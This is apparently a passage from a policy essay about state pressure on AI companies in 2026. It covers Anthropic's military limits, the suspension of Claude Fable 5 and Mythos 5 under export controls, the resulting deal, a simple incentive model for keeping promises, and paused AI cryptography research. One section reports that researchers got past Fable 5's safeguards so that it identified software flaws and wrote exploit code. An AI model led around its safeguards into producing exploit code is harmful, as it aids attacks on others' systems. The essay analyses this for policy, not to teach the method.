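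Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had never interfered with a government mission. If so, the limits had not yet stopped the military from doing anything, and the company accepted losses to preserve a constraint on future use. The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers, just as new lenders replaced the banks that left the Dakota Access loan.

In the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development but defended its military limits against a far more direct threat. One difference is that the military limits left it free to keep building and selling better models, while a pause would have put the whole business behind its rivals. The refusal is therefore good evidence about these two limits, but weaker evidence about how Anthropic would treat a promise that could make it fall behind.

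The government didn't act as a single customer either. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites a Financial Times report that the NSA was using a Mythos model to conduct cyberattacks. One part of the state was punishing the company while another relied on its product, which must have weakened the threat somewhat.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

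On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national.

The Commerce Department issued its order under export controls, which can treat showing a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

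Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, prompted the government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 by finding a way around the model's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complied with the directive but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

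Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. That is a good answer to the specific report, but it doesn't settle whether someone could have pushed the same method further. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic considered the unprotected model too dangerous for the public, so Fable's safety depended on safeguards that somebody had just partly bypassed. However, no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

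Anthropic's talks with the Commerce Department began on June 15, amid accusations of "recklessness" and a demand from more than 100 security experts that the government reverse the order (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" in a letter (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

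According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed, in return for the lifting of the restrictions, to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to do so or circumstances changed.

### What the suspension changed

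The state's order fully explains the suspension, since Anthropic thought it had followed its own rules. The causes of what followed are more mixed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had described the bypass as minor, so it probably would not have inconvenienced its customers this way without the order. It also had an obvious commercial reason to settle quickly.

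Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with help from its staff and a share of its computing power. It describes the industry standard it hopes will follow as "voluntary", but the government had just shown that it could act against a company that displeased it.

A penalty of this size could make promises much more credible than California's fines do. Suppose a company earns $10 million a day from a model. Losing it for 18 days would cost $180 million, or 180 times the state's maximum for one violation. But the threat supports a particular rule only if following that rule makes the penalty less likely. Let q be the chance that a company suffers the loss S even though it complied. The earlier condition for keeping a promise then becomes

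c < (p − q)S + B

If a breach brings a 50 percent chance of suspension and compliance brings none, the threat gives a company a $90 million incentive to comply. If a compliant company still faces a 40 percent chance, the incentive falls to $18 million. An order without specifics raises q, the compliant company's risk of suspension, because the company can't tell which precaution would have prevented the order. Lutnick's conditions lowered q somewhat, although "if circumstances change" leaves officials wide discretion. This lends some support to Anthropic's request for a power to block releases that is written into law and "grounded in technical facts", even though the company has an interest in limiting officials' discretion.

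OpenAI's behavior later that month suggests that rivals noticed. At the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the full launch. Sobhan quotes Altman's complaint that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". An executive order from earlier in June had only asked companies to voluntarily offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Altman's reluctance suggests that OpenAI restricted the launch more because of state pressure than because of its own framework.

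Outsiders may also find it harder to learn the results of the government's tests. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that officials told the Commerce Department's testing center to stop publishing its model evaluations, days after the order gave national security agencies a larger role.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing its models' attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two findings that did not affect systems in use: a serious weakness in a proposed digital signature scheme and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher.

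The companies' later findings were more sensitive. In December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they defended this kind of testing as best practice, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

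Press reports describe something more drastic than that statement does. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

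These accounts can be reconciled. The joint statement defends research in general without saying that any was under way, and the companies declined to publish "exact discovery timelines", which would have helped outsiders date a pause. On November 30, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of some newer encryption standards, which seems inconsistent with a pause. But the work may have been finished before October, or the pause may cover only attacks on systems now in use.

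State pressure is the best-supported cause of whatever pause there was. Neither company cited its safety framework, although restricting access to a dangerous finding is a precaution such a framework might require. The companies' commercial interests were mostly against pausing. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Treating this as a loss of about two-thirds of the lead would be an exaggeration, because the pause applied to one field of research and the companies kept improving their models in others.

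Cooperation also had commercial benefits. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and in September Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) had described them as trying to reassure investors and governments at once. A company that ignored the NSA and then leaked a way to break bank encryption would have struggled to reassure either. Altman said the government had "correctly" decided that it should make such choices.

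The NSA is considering firmer rules under which researchers might need security clearances for sensitive work and the agency might see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One obvious problem is that foreign laboratories would be free to continue. Some non-American cryptographers could also lose access to their own results. The agency's motives may be mixed, because a code-breaking agency can exploit an undisclosed weakness as well as warn people about it. In this case, it issued a public warning on December 2, sooner than the companies expected.

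VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he doesn't name, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, an assessor can no longer assume that a delay a company attributes to its framework was the company's own decision. That includes OpenAI's hold on GPT-6 Astra in August and Anthropic's postponed training in the autumn, though nothing published shows that officials ordered either. Dated records of government requests, released after a year or two if secrecy requires it, would help assessors tell whose decision a delay was.

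In the joint statement, both companies promised to move their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. This promise is easier to check because anyone who connects to a company's public servers can see which key exchange method they offer. Outsiders can follow that part of the migration without asking either company or the NSA, but they will still have to take the companies' word about internal systems.
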